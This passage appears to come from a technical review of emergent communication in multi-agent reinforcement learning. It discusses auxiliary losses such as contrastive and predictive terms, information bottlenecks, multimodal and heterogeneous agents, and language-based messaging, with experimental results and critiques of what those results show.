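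Agents that each learn to describe their own view can also end up with different codes. The method in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, called CACL, trains messages about the same situation to be similar. For a message m, a matching message m⁺ and all the other messages mₖ in the batch (including m⁺), the loss is

L = −log [exp(m·m⁺/η) / Σₖ exp(m·mₖ/η)]

averaged over all the matching messages. Messages match if agents sent them within five steps of each other in the same episode. Messages from other episodes serve as contrasts. All messages have length 1, so the dot product is highest when two of them point the same way, and the temperature η is 0.1.

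Suppose the match has a dot product of 0.9 with m and there is one contrasting message. If the contrasting message's dot product with m is also 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If training lowers it to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

The researchers compared CACL with reconstruction, DIAL, a listening term and agents without messages, using six random seeds. CACL did best in all three tasks, though its advantage in a traffic junction was small because cars already did well there without messages. The researchers also gave different agents the same observations and measured how similar their messages were, where a score of 1 means the messages point in the same direction. In a predator-prey task, CACL scored 0.95, reconstruction 0.89 and DIAL 0.66.

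In the search game, a probe correctly identified which of five regions contained the goal from 91 per cent of CACL messages, compared with 76 per cent for reconstruction and 68 per cent for DIAL. Each agent sees the goal only relative to itself, but the goal's position on the map is the same for all of them, so their messages can have that in common. However, the loss favours anything that distinguishes one episode from another, whether or not the receiver needs it, and discourages messages about things that change within five steps, such as a car's decision to brake.

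As with reconstruction, adding reward gradients didn't help. CACL combined with DIAL did worse than CACL alone in two tasks and about the same in the search game.

### SCALE-COMM

Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, extended this approach to stop codes from drifting during training. Their system computes a vector for each agent with a shared encoder and shapes these vectors with five terms:

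| Term | Weight | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-agent contrast | 1.0 | Agents in similar situations have similar vectors |
| Prediction over time | 0.8 | A vector helps identify the same agent's later vectors |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.5 | Small changes in the observation barely change the vector |
| Prototypes | 0.3 | Vectors cluster around a limited set of shared examples |
| Invariance | 0.2 | Noise and updates to the encoder barely change the vector |

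The full loss is L_RL + λ(t)L_SSL, where L_SSL is the weighted sum of these five terms. Abouelyazid and Hammad write that λ(t) starts low and rises so that the agents can first learn to act. Their published algorithm instead trains the encoder on the five terms alone, using data from a hand-written policy, and then trains the policy by PPO with only the prediction term added.

Abouelyazid and Hammad compared SCALE-COMM with reconstruction, CACL and versions of both with DIAL's gradients, using five seeds. SCALE-COMM succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time in the traffic junction and earned the highest reward in the predator-prey task, about 35. In the search game, the approximate numbers of steps were:

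| Method | Without DIAL's gradients | With DIAL's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 215 | 200 |
| CACL | 175 | 140 |
| SCALE-COMM | 120 | not tested |

In this comparison, DIAL's gradients helped both older methods, which they had not done in the original experiments. The comparison also lacks agents trained by reward alone and agents without messages, so it cannot show how much SCALE-COMM improves on either.

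In a simulated warehouse with three robots, SCALE-COMM completed 37.2 deliveries per episode. Three general methods for learning image representations, adapted to the same task, completed between 35.1 and 35.3. The gain was about 5 per cent, and the standard deviations ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 deliveries. On average, SCALE-COMM took 77 per cent longer to run than the simpler methods.

These results are also weak evidence about communication, because SCALE-COMM's agents don't send each other messages while they work. Each robot's policy receives its own vector and a weighted summary of the available tasks, so tests of listening, such as replacing a partner's message, can't be run. The improvement probably comes from a better encoding of each robot's own observations.

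### Predicting the next observation

MARC, the system by Pina and colleagues, trains messages to help predict what agents will observe next. This is meant to make them more informative than messages trained by reward alone. A recurrent network g receives an agent's earlier observations and messages, and the extra term is its average squared error over the episode:

L_pred = (1/(T − 1)) × Σₜ ‖oₜ₊₁ − g(oₜ, mₜ)‖²

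Pina and colleagues motivate this with a theorem, H(o | o⁻) ≥ H(o | o⁻, m⁻), where the minus signs mark earlier values. In other words, knowing the earlier messages never makes the next observation less predictable. But the inequality holds for any message, even a useless one, for which the two sides are equal, so it doesn't show that the extra term makes messages useful.

Prediction also shares a weakness with reconstruction, since much of the next observation may be irrelevant to the task. For example, the vehicle most needs to know the sector when it is still far from its goal, but knowing the sector doesn't help predict what it will sense until it is close.

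Pina and colleagues added MARC to VDN and QMIX, two standard methods that combine the agents' separate Q-values into a team value during training. They compared it with VDN and QMIX without messages, CommNet, TarMAC, and MASIA, which combines messages to predict the overall state. The tests covered four StarCraft battles, a predator-prey game, a tree-cutting game and a traffic junction with ten cars. They report the results as learning curves and don't state the number of seeds.

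The clearest result came from the predator-prey game, where four agents earn 20 points for catching a prey together and lose points if one tries alone. Communication did not seem critical when the penalty was 2 points, but only MARC and CommNet succeeded when it was 3 or 4. MARC also gave the best results in the tree-cutting game and the traffic junction, but it helped VDN little in the easiest StarCraft battle.

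These comparisons don't isolate the prediction term, because MARC also has its own attention mechanism. Pina and colleagues trained a version without the term, but compared only the messages, not the rewards. With the term, message values ranged from about −4 to 4 instead of −10 to 10, and one agent's message entropy fell from 2.07 to about 1.3. They interpret this as the messages becoming less ambiguous. However, multiplying every message by 0.4 would lower this kind of entropy by at least 0.9 without changing what the receiver could learn from them, so the smaller range could explain the whole drop.

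### Limiting the information in a message

An information bottleneck penalises messages for carrying information about the observation:

L = L_RL + β × I(m; o)

A sender then benefits from transmitting a bit only if that bit raises the reward by more than the penalty. In the example with the goal's side and the brightness, reporting the side can do this but reporting the brightness can't. The bottleneck therefore addresses the main objection to reconstruction, but it penalises much the same quantity that the signalling term encourages.

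The timing of the penalty therefore matters. In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, a perfect code raises the success rate by 50 percentage points if the receiver follows every signal. If the receiver is only 2 points more likely to choose act 1 after signal 1 than after signal 2, the same code adds only 1 point. With a penalty of β = 0.1 per bit, the sender's best reply to this receiver is a signal that matches the state about 53 per cent of the time, which gives the receiver little to learn from. A penalty that starts near zero and rises once the agents communicate would avoid this problem.

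Learned gates can cause a more serious problem if each message carries a fixed penalty. At 0.05 per message, the sender in this example does best by staying silent, so the receiver learns nothing. IC3Net's gate has no such penalty, which may be why it stays open in cooperative tasks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes other systems that filter messages by estimated benefit or send only when a trigger exceeds a threshold.

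A milder limit can speed up learning. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, tested a penalty like the first of the two in their 2025 work, which favours messages concentrated in a few entries. They divide the size of each entry by the total, which gives shares pₖ, and compute

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The message (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 2 and (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 0. The score measures how concentrated a message is, not how much information it carries, because a single entry can still take many values. The table shows success rates in a traffic junction with five cars and one round of messages.

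| Design | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| TarMAC | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| IC3Net | 0.85 | over 0.98 |
| MAGIC | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| GA-Comm | 0.94 | 0.94 |

MAGIC and GA-Comm are graph-based designs that learn which agents should communicate. GA-Comm's success rate didn't improve with the penalty, but it levelled off after 841 epochs instead of 1,371. CommNet took longer, 1,091 epochs instead of 971. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps by narrowing the range of codes agents must search. One strong penalty setting made IC3Net's training unstable, although IC3Net still did better on average than without the penalty.

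They meant the penalty to be light while agents perform poorly and heavier as the agents improve. But in their formula, the weight is inversely proportional to the term it multiplies, so the success rate cancels out. Within the limits they set, the penalty stays at about 1 per cent of the rest of the loss.

Short messages are also risky on an unreliable channel, because losing one can remove something essential. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* addresses this by changing the team's reward:

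r′ = r + α × I(reliable messages; actions) − β × I(damaged messages; actions)

The training program estimates both quantities with neural networks and sums them over all pairs of agents. Receivers learn to rely on intact messages and ignore damaged ones. Like the social-influence reward, the first quantity rewards any response to a message, helpful or not, so the task's reward still has to determine what the response should be.

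### What each aid needs in training

The aids differ in how much the agents have to share while they learn:

| Aid | What training needs |
|---|---|
| Signalling term | The sender's own history and message probabilities |
| Listening term | The receiver's own history, including received messages |
| Social influence | The receiver's policy, or a model of it |
| Reconstruction | The sender's own observations |
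| CACL | The messages an agent sends and receives |
| SCALE-COMM | A shared encoder and other agents' vectors |
| MARC | Shared weights and a central network that combines Q-values |
| Concentration penalty | The messages and the team's success rate, in centrally trained systems |
| Reliability reward | The state of each link, and the messages and actions of all agents |

The signalling and listening terms, reconstruction and CACL all work with local data, so they suit agents whose designers won't share weights or gradients. These methods still require some agreement beforehand. Lin and colleagues assume that all agents have the same architecture and reconstruction loss, and every CACL agent has to train on the same contrastive loss. CACL's agents also train together, and their codes worked poorly with partners from other training runs.

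Sharing more during training doesn't necessarily produce better communication. In the experiments in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, CACL and reconstruction used only local data, and both outperformed DIAL, which passes gradients between agents.

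## What happens with images, sound and mixed inputs

In the vehicle example, the observer's input states which sector holds the goal. A real drone would have to work this out from camera images, perhaps combined with sound, and the vehicle might carry a laser scanner instead of a camera. Each of these changes causes a different problem:

| Change | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input instead of tidy symbols | The observer receives pixels | The agent has to learn to see from the same reward that teaches it to communicate |
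| Several modalities in one agent | The observer has a camera and a microphone | One input can dominate the vector that combines them |
| Different modalities in different agents | The observer has a camera, the vehicle a laser scanner | The agents' hidden vectors do not correspond |

A modality is a kind of input, such as images, sound or text. Researchers use "multimodal" both for an agent that receives several modalities and for a team whose members receive one each, so readers can't tell from the word alone which problem an experiment tests.

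### Learning to see from the task's reward

In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, expected success was (1 + (p − q)(a − b))/2, where p − q measures signalling and a − b measures listening. Now suppose the sender has to recognise the state in an image, and gets it right with probability e. Expected success becomes

J = (1 + (2e − 1)(p − q)(a − b)) / 2

If an untrained network recognises the state 52 per cent of the time, 2e − 1 is 0.04. The sender's gradient is multiplied by this factor, so it starts 25 times smaller than if the sender were told the state. The gradient for e is (p − q)(a − b), so the vision layers also get almost no training signal until the agents have begun to communicate. If both differences start at 0.04, this gradient is 0.0016. If the receiver also has to interpret images, that adds another small factor.

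Designers usually avoid the problem by using a vision network already trained on another task and keeping its weights fixed. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such experiments show how messages relate to the input, but not how communication shapes perception.

Images are harder for agents to use than symbols, even after a pretrained network has processed them. In *CHMARL*, Sharma, Goyal and colleagues had a drone and a humanoid robot find an object in a simulated home and move it to a new place. The agents received either camera images processed this way or a list of visible objects and their relations, such as a mug on a table. In a home they had not trained in, the best method completed 29 per cent of tasks with the lists and 12 per cent with images. The agents shared which room the object was in through a message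 format the researchers had designed, so the gap can't come from a failure to invent a code.

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained their agents without pretraining. A speaker saw a target object and sent a string of symbols, and a listener had to pick the target from several candidates. Both agents learned through REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 when the listener chose correctly.

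In the symbolic version, each object was a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a tail. With messages of up to ten symbols, the listener picked the right object out of five 98.5 per cent of the time in training and 81.6 per cent for new objects. Topographic similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.26, depending on the maximum message length.

In the pixel version, the agents saw images of single coloured shapes, and their vision networks started from random weights. The table shows the agents' success on images outside the training set in four variants of this game.

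| Game | Success | Success from guessing | Different messages used | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 93.6% | 5% | 1,068 | 0.13 |
| 2 candidates | 93.4% | 50% | 13 | 0.006 |
| 2 candidates, agents see the target in different places | 85.7% | 50% | 8 | 0.07 |
| The same, with equal numbers of shapes and colours | 89.9% | 50% | 5 | 0.06 |

Agents can learn to see and to communicate from the same reward, at least with simple scenes. Some runs never converged, but Lazaridou and colleagues don't say how many. They conclude that structured messages are most likely to emerge from structured input. The scores fit this, but the symbolic and image versions also used different objects and different numbers of candidates. Even untrained agents tended to describe similar symbolic objects with similar messages, so structured input can produce some structure without any learning.

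The content of the pixel agents' messages depended heavily on the game. With 20 candidates, the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. When the agents saw the target in different places, position was no longer useful and the messages mainly described colour. In the last game, the five messages divided the objects perfectly by colour, regardless of shape.

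The vision networks also changed with the game. A probe could identify the object's colour from the speaker's network 82 per cent of the time in the last game, but only 25 per cent in the game with 20 candidates, where guessing would give 12 per cent. A vision network trained only through such a game may therefore encode little about features that another task requires. The choice of game did not affect every feature this way, however, since position remained easy to read in all four games.

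### Success on random noise

Agents with good pretrained vision can still communicate about the wrong things. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver look at the same two photographs. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to pick out the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs from the same two categories, such as another beaver and another bayonet. This version was meant to make the agents communicate about concepts instead of details of a particular picture.

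The agents received vectors from a pretrained vision network. After training, the researchers replaced these vectors with random numbers. The table shows how often the receiver chose correctly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

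Random numbers don't depict objects, so the agents must have been using something other than concepts. When the researchers swapped the target within a random pair, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. A symbol apparently meant something like "the one with more of this property", whatever the two inputs were.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared how the agents represented images. For every pair of images, they measured how similar an agent's two vectors were, then correlated these similarities between agents. The method resembles topographic similarity, but uses hidden vectors instead of messages. In successful runs where both agents saw the same photographs, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the original vision network was only 0.33. The agents' representations had become alike but reflected less of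 what the pictures showed. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network and −0.27 in the sender.

The harder version was also much less reliable. Of 100 seeds, 96 succeeded with the same photographs and only 19 with different ones.

Later agents did not show the same weakness. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) used a game with 64 candidate images in which the sender sees only the target, so it can't compare two inputs. Their agents performed at chance on images of noise. However, Mahaut and colleagues also passed the noise through the vision network, which may turn all such images into nearly the same vector, while Bouchacourt and Baroni bypassed that network.

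### One agent with several kinds of input

An agent with a camera and a microphone normally has a separate encoder for each and combines their outputs in one hidden vector. If one input has larger values or is easier to learn from, it can affect this vector far more than the other.

For example, suppose an agent estimates a value as s = w₁v + w₂a, where v comes from the camera and a from the microphone. Whenever the correct value is 1, v is 3 and a is 1, so the inputs are equally informative. Both weights start at 0, and each update raises a weight in proportion to its input. The weights stop changing when s reaches 1, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The camera then supplies 0.9 of the estimate and the microphone 0.1. If it gets dark and v drops to 0, the estimate drops to 0.1, although the sound is as clear as before.

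Rescaling the inputs would fix the imbalance in this example. It would not help if the camera were easier to learn from, because the error would shrink before the network had learned to use the sound. An agent that sends its hidden vector as a message, as in CommNet, would pass the imbalance on to its teammates.

Few studies test this case directly, and the clearest one in multi-agent reinforcement learning involves no messages. Liu, Li and Amato (2026), in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to find objects by sight and sound in five simulated buildings. They limited vision to depth images of 16 × 16 pixels with a 10-degree field of view. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

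| Building | Both see | Both hear | Both see and hear | One sees, one hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 93.7 | 88.2 | 85.9 | 95.7 |
| Corridor | 14.5 | 25.3 | 14.3 | 21.5 |
| Apartment | 79.0 | 38.2 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
| Ranch | 39.0 | 42.2 | 18.9 | 64.6 |
| Maze | 19.0 | 19.6 | 26.2 | 12.1 |

Adding hearing to a pair of agents that could already see helped only in the maze, the largest building. In the ranch, it halved the success rate, and a pair with one agent that only saw and one that only heard did best by a wide margin.

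Much of the problem in the ranch came from vectors that were too small. When Liu and colleagues increased the embedding size from 100 to 180, agents with both senses improved from 18.9 to 73.3 per cent and overtook the specialists, who reached 68.8 per cent. The larger vectors made the model only about 5 per cent bigger. Extra senses can therefore be an advantage if the agent's vectors are large enough to represent them.

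Another result suggests that the smaller agents with both senses made little use of what they saw. When the researchers raised the image resolution from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32, pairs with only vision improved from 12.8 to 63.5 per cent, but pairs with both senses improved only from 15.4 to 19.2 per cent. This could be because sound dominated the combined vector, or because these agents had failed to learn much. Removing one sense at a time from the trained agents would help to distinguish these explanations.

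### When the agents' vectors do not correspond

Suppose one agent's sound encoder represents a bark as (1, 0) and a siren as (0, 1), while another agent's image encoder represents a fire engine as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1). If the first agent hears a bark and sends its vector, a receiver that compares that vector directly with its own will choose the fire engine instead of the dog. Averaging the two agents' vectors also fails, because it treats a bark and a fire engine as the same thing.

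Training can produce a layer that swaps the two numbers, which would fix this. But such a layer can't restore a distinction that one of the encoders never makes. If the image encoder gives dogs and wolves the same vector, the receiver can't tell them apart however good the message is. Agents with different kinds of input also can't share encoder weights, so they lose some of the benefit of parameter sharing.

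Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues introduced the standard experiment with mixed inputs in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017). The sender sees a photograph of a mammal, and the receiver must pick the matching description from short written descriptions of 60 mammals. They exchange binary messages for up to ten rounds, and the receiver decides when to stop. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes its definition of a multimodal game from this work.

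The receiver's first choice was correct 86 per cent of the time, and its first six choices included the right animal 96.6 per cent of the time. These results varied by less than a percentage point across six random seeds, which is unusually stable. Both agents used pretrained encoders, and the receiver saw the correct answer during training, so the agents needed reward only to learn what messages to send and when to stop.

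The agents trained by Evtimova and colleagues did worse on ten mammals they had never seen than on familiar ones. With 32-bit messages, the receiver ranked the right animal in its top seven of 70 up to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Shorter messages lowered this figure but hardly affected accuracy on familiar mammals. The researchers suggest that limiting message length leads agents to develop a code specialised for the animals in the training set.

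Training only the receiver, with the sender's weights frozen before it had learned anything, led to much worse performance. This showed that the sender had learned something when both were trained, because the receiver could not simply learn to decode an untrained sender's messages.

### Sound to images

Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, adapted this game so that the sender hears a sound and the receiver must pick a matching image. They compared this setup with one in which both agents receive sound. One dataset has six artificial classes, such as circle, heart and star, each with its own waveform. Another matches photographs with everyday noises, such as wolves with barking. The table shows accuracy and the entropy of the receiver's choice, which is higher when the receiver is less certain.

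| Bits per message | Accuracy, sound to image | Accuracy, sound to sound | Uncertainty, sound to image | Uncertainty, sound to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 70% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 81% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 83% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 85% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

With five-bit messages, the mixed pairs were 17 percentage points less accurate and their receivers were twice as uncertain. With ten bits or more, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared, but the mixed receivers remained less certain. Pitzer and Mihai interpret the mismatch as noise in the channel, which longer messages can overcome.

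Five bits give 32 messages, far more than six classes require, so the mixed pairs didn't run out of messages. They either found a worse code or needed some redundancy to make up for errors. A single one-bit message can identify at most two of the six classes, and both kinds of pair did about as well as that limit allows. Being able to exchange several messages apparently added little.

The 17-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks because the table gives only the highest accuracy in each condition, without the number of seeds or the spread of results across them. The sound-to-sound pairs scored 87 per cent with five bits but 82 per cent with ten, although a longer message can carry everything a shorter one can. Chance variation between runs may therefore amount to several points. The gap is also large at only one message length.

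Receivers in the mixed pairs also work with images, while the others work with sound, so the difference in results may come from images being harder to classify rather than from the mismatch between agents. Testing a pair that uses images on both sides would help to settle this. Both encoders were pretrained and each agent had only one modality, so the experiment does not test whether agents can learn to perceive or can combine several inputs.

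### What the sender's messages contained

In the artificial dataset, the pitch of a sound was random and unrelated to the shape, but Pitzer and Mihai found that low-pitched sounds tended to get similar messages, even when the receiver worked with images. Mixed senders showed this pattern less clearly than the others, but they still used some of the channel for information their partners had no use for.

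Pitzer and Mihai then flipped individual bits in ten-bit messages. They called a bit constant if it had the same value more than 90 per cent of the time, and variable otherwise. Flipping variable bits barely affected accuracy, though it lowered accuracy more in the sound-to-sound pairs. Flipping constant bits lowered accuracy sharply, so the researchers conclude that these bits carry the most information about the class.

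That conclusion doesn't follow for a bit that is constant across all the classes. In their main example, flipping the last bit of the message for "heart" from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to chance. But this bit was normally 0 for every class, so it carried no information about the class. The flip probably lowered accuracy because the receiver had hardly ever seen a 1 in that position. Lowe and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar inputs applies here too. The test does support the weaker conclusion that the receiver responds to the whole pattern and not to each bit separately.

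### Changing partners

Pitzer and Mihai also took a sender that had trained with an image receiver and paired it with a sound receiver from another team. They then continued training and measured the sender's accuracy with both partners:

| Extra training epochs | Original partner (images) | New partner (sound) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
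| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

A working partnership with the new partner took only 15 more epochs, compared with 200 for the initial training. However, the sender became worse at communicating with its original partner, and this decline grew with further training. Alternating between the two partners during training might limit it.

The initial failure is only weak evidence about the effect of modality. Chauhan and Bera's observers and vehicles also did worse than guessing with partners from other runs, although all the runs used the same kinds of agents. Here the sender and its new partner even had the same modality. Measuring the effect of modality would require also pairing the sender with an image receiver from another run.

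### How much do different encoders matter?

Agents that work with images may have different vision networks, for example because different companies built them. Mahaut and colleagues tested seven pretrained networks in every combination. They kept the networks fixed and trained small added layers, passing the receiver's error back to the sender through a continuous message. The table shows how often the receiver picked the right image out of 64.

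| Test | Numbers per message | Same network | Different networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 16 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Familiar categories | 64 | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| New categories | 16 | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| New categories | 64 | 94.8% | 82.2% |
| Faces | 64 | 98.1% | 48.1% |

On familiar categories, the difference was small with short messages and disappeared with longer ones, much as in Pitzer and Mihai's experiment. It was far larger for things the agents had not communicated about. The added layers evidently learned to translate between the networks for the training images, but the translation was less reliable for other images.

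New agents easily learned an existing code. With 64 numbers per message, they all reached at least 90 per cent accuracy while the other agents' weights stayed fixed. Mahaut and colleagues found no significant relationship between how similarly two networks represented images and how well they communicated.

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, did find that communication got worse as vision networks became less alike. Their agents have no shared reward and exchange no gradients. Two agents see differently cropped versions of a photograph, and the speaker proposes a caption c* made of five symbols that have no meaning at first. The listener produces its own caption c and accepts the speaker's with probability

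r = min(1, p(v | c*) / p(v | c))

where p(v | c) is the listener's estimate of how well a caption fits what it sees, v. If the speaker's caption fits half as well as the listener's own, the listener accepts it half the time. It then trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles.

The researchers tried three pairs of vision networks, with three seeds each. The table's similarity scores are the same kind of correlation that Bouchacourt and Baroni used. The last column shows how often an agent picked the right image out of ten from its partner's caption.

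| Vision networks | Similarity of the networks | Similarity of the agents' captions | Right image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% |
| Same type, different sizes | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| Different training methods | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% |

Even the pair of agents with the least similar networks did better than agents that never accepted each other's captions. When their networks differed in size, agents that did not communicate found the right image 9.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The least similar pair shared fewer captions, and each covered a broader range of images. Their code also fitted one agent's representation of the world better than the other's.

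The listeners' ability to reject proposals was essential. When they accepted every proposal, the agents still agreed closely, but they used only about 4 different captions instead of 91 and found the right image 15.8 per cent of the time.

Mismatch may not be the only cause of these results. In the least similar pair, the network that was trained differently may also have produced less useful vectors for this task. Pairing two copies of that network would show whether it does better with a partner like itself. Ochiai and colleagues acknowledge that three pairings and one collection of photographs are a narrow basis for a general rule.

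These results may differ from those of Mahaut and colleagues because of the training method. Mahaut and colleagues' agents had a common goal, continuous messages and gradients that directly corrected the sender's translation, while Ochiai and colleagues' agents had none of these. Agents trained as one system can apparently overcome large differences between their encoders, at least for familiar images.

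### When different sensors make messages more valuable

Agents with different sensors have more to tell each other. In *A perspective on multi-agent communication for information fusion* (2019), Saha, Speranzon and colleagues trained one agent that sees only colours and another that sees only shapes. Both have to reach the same landmark, such as a blue circle. The colour agent is told "circle" and the shape agent is told "blue", so neither can identify the landmark alone.

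Both agents reached the target in 80 per cent of episodes with two bits per message, 89.5 per cent with three and 98.9 per cent with four. With three bits, they referred to landmarks by position, such as "topmost" or "leftmost", but these descriptions failed when the target was in the middle or on the right. With four bits, each word stood for a colour or shape.

But complementary sensors didn't guarantee communication. In a harder task with six landmarks, the agents at first received only a penalty for their distance from the target. They learned to ignore the messages and stand still. Both reached the target in 0.5 per cent of episodes. A bonus for touching the target raised this to 61.6 per cent.

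In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues tested a more realistic task. A navigator with a camera has to visit three coloured objects in a set order inside a scanned building. An oracle has a map showing the objects but doesn't know which one comes next. At every step, the two agents exchange two rounds of messages, and each message is two numbers long. The table shows the share of objects the navigator found after 50 million training steps.

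| Agents | Objects found |
|---|---|
| Navigator alone | 26% |
| Random messages | 24–28% |
| Messages of two unrestricted numbers | 63% |
| Messages as weights on two learned words | 70% |
| One agent with both map and camera | 70% |

Communication more than doubled the navigator's success rate. With the better kind of message, it succeeded as often as a single agent given both inputs, though the single agent took slightly more efficient routes. Unlike Liu and colleagues' agents, which had trouble combining sight and sound, the single agent combined its inputs without difficulty, perhaps because its map was already a grid rather than another raw signal.

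The navigator relied on messages only when it could not see the goal. Replacing them with random ones while the goal was in view made no difference. When the researchers placed a false goal in the building without adding it to the oracle's map, the share of objects found fell to 29 per cent, because the navigator acted on what its camera showed.

The designers also made the task easier by having a program centre the map on the navigator and rotate it to match the navigator's heading before the oracle's network processed it, so "ahead" meant the same thing to both agents. In preliminary tests where the oracle didn't know the navigator's position, the agents learned neither the task nor a useful code. Training with purely discrete messages, using the Gumbel-softmax, also failed, which Patel and colleagues attribute partly to the complexity of the visual input.

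## Starting from pretrained language instead of from nothing

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This is called pretraining because it comes before training on any particular task. If the observer and the vehicle both ran such a model, the observer could send "east" and the vehicle would interpret it correctly without any training on the task.

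Pretraining on language settles which code the agents use. The four sectors have 24 perfect codes, but English has only one word for each sector. Pretraining also provides a receiver that already responds to the signals. In Lewis's game, the sender's gradient is half the receiver's responsiveness, a − b, so it is 0.01 for an untrained receiver with a − b = 0.02 and nearly 0.5 for one that already responds correctly. Similarly, agents pretrained on images don't have to learn vision from the task's reward.

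Chen and colleagues find language models attractive because they can adapt to new tasks and teammates with little additional training. But these models require a much larger network, and their messages are slower.

### What a text message costs

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small language models of about half a billion weights each on a data-centre graphics processor. One model wrote an 80-token message and the other used it to answer a question. The exchange took 1,596 milliseconds. Writing the message took 1,312 of those, because a model has to run all its layers again for each new token.

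The vehicle in Chauhan and Bera's simulation acts every 25 milliseconds and has four seconds to reach the goal. An 80-token message would take a third of those four seconds. The single word "east" would take about 36 milliseconds, including the time to read a short prompt, so brief messages are much more practical.

Half a billion weights take up a gigabyte at 16 bits each. Running a network requires roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so each token needs about a billion operations. A small agent network with 100,000 weights needs about 200,000 operations to choose an action and a message.

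### Teaching agents a small language

Agents can learn a human language without a large model. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agents start with untrained networks and learn a vocabulary of 6 to 11 words while they learn the task. A program called the oracle uses fixed rules to turn each observation into a description, such as "Prey North".

At each step, an agent in this system, LAMARL, does the following:

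1. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's observation into a hidden vector.
2. A second network, the communication policy, reduces this vector to 16 numbers that represent what to report.
3. A decoder turns the 16 numbers into words, which the agent broadcasts.
4. A language encoder turns the whole team's words into a vector, and another recurrent network combines it with earlier messages.
5. The agent chooses an action from its observation and the messages.

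The training loss has four terms:

L = β₁L_policy + β₂L_value + β₃L_caption + β₄L_match

The first two come from MAPPO. The third trains the agent to reproduce the oracle's description:

L_caption = −Σₖ ln p(word k | observation, earlier words)

If the decoder gives "Prey" a probability of 0.8 and then "North" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.92. Raising the second probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.33. The fourth term trains the language encoder to map a description to a vector similar to those of the observations it describes and different from those of other observations. Each term's weight β is 1 divided by the term's value in the previous training iteration, which keeps any one term from dominating.

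The language terms also adjust the observation encoders, so learning to describe a scene changes the hidden vector the agent uses to choose its actions.

The researchers compared LAMARL with agents that sent no messages and with three kinds of emergent communication, in which continuous messages were trained by reward, by reward with a reconstruction term, or to resemble vectors of the oracle's descriptions. They used five tasks, including predator-prey games and foraging, with seven runs per method. LAMARL achieved the best final performance in all five and learned fastest in three. It started slowly in a task where two agents must find landmarks of the same colour, and ordinary emergent communication nearly matched it there.

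LAMARL's messages averaged 1.19 tokens, which would take about four bits with its small vocabulary. The emergent messages contained two or four real numbers, which take 64 or 128 bits at the usual 32-bit precision.

But LAMARL also had help that most of its competitors lacked. The researchers wrote the oracle to mention only what mattered for the task, so the agents did not have to learn what to report. LAMARL's communication policy also had 16 outputs, while the emergent systems had two or four, and the wider layer may explain some of the difference.

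Ablation tests give better evidence that language training itself helps. In a predator-prey game, agents that learned to describe their observations did better than agents that didn't, both when no agents communicated and when all of them sent the oracle's descriptions. LAMARL's own messages worked about as well as the oracle's. Agents that sent their raw observations did worse than agents that sent words, although the observations contained more information.

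The researchers then assembled teams of four from up to four separate training runs and tested each combination over 25,000 episodes. Mixing agents lowered success for every method that used messages, but LAMARL did best in every combination and declined only moderately. Its agents shared a vocabulary but may have had different habits of movement. They had all learned from the same oracle, so the test doesn't show how they would cope with a partner that described the world differently.

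A person can also send messages to these agents. Inserting "north", "south" or "east" made the agents more likely to move in that direction, which is direct evidence of positive listening. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to move west.

### Passing hidden activations between language models

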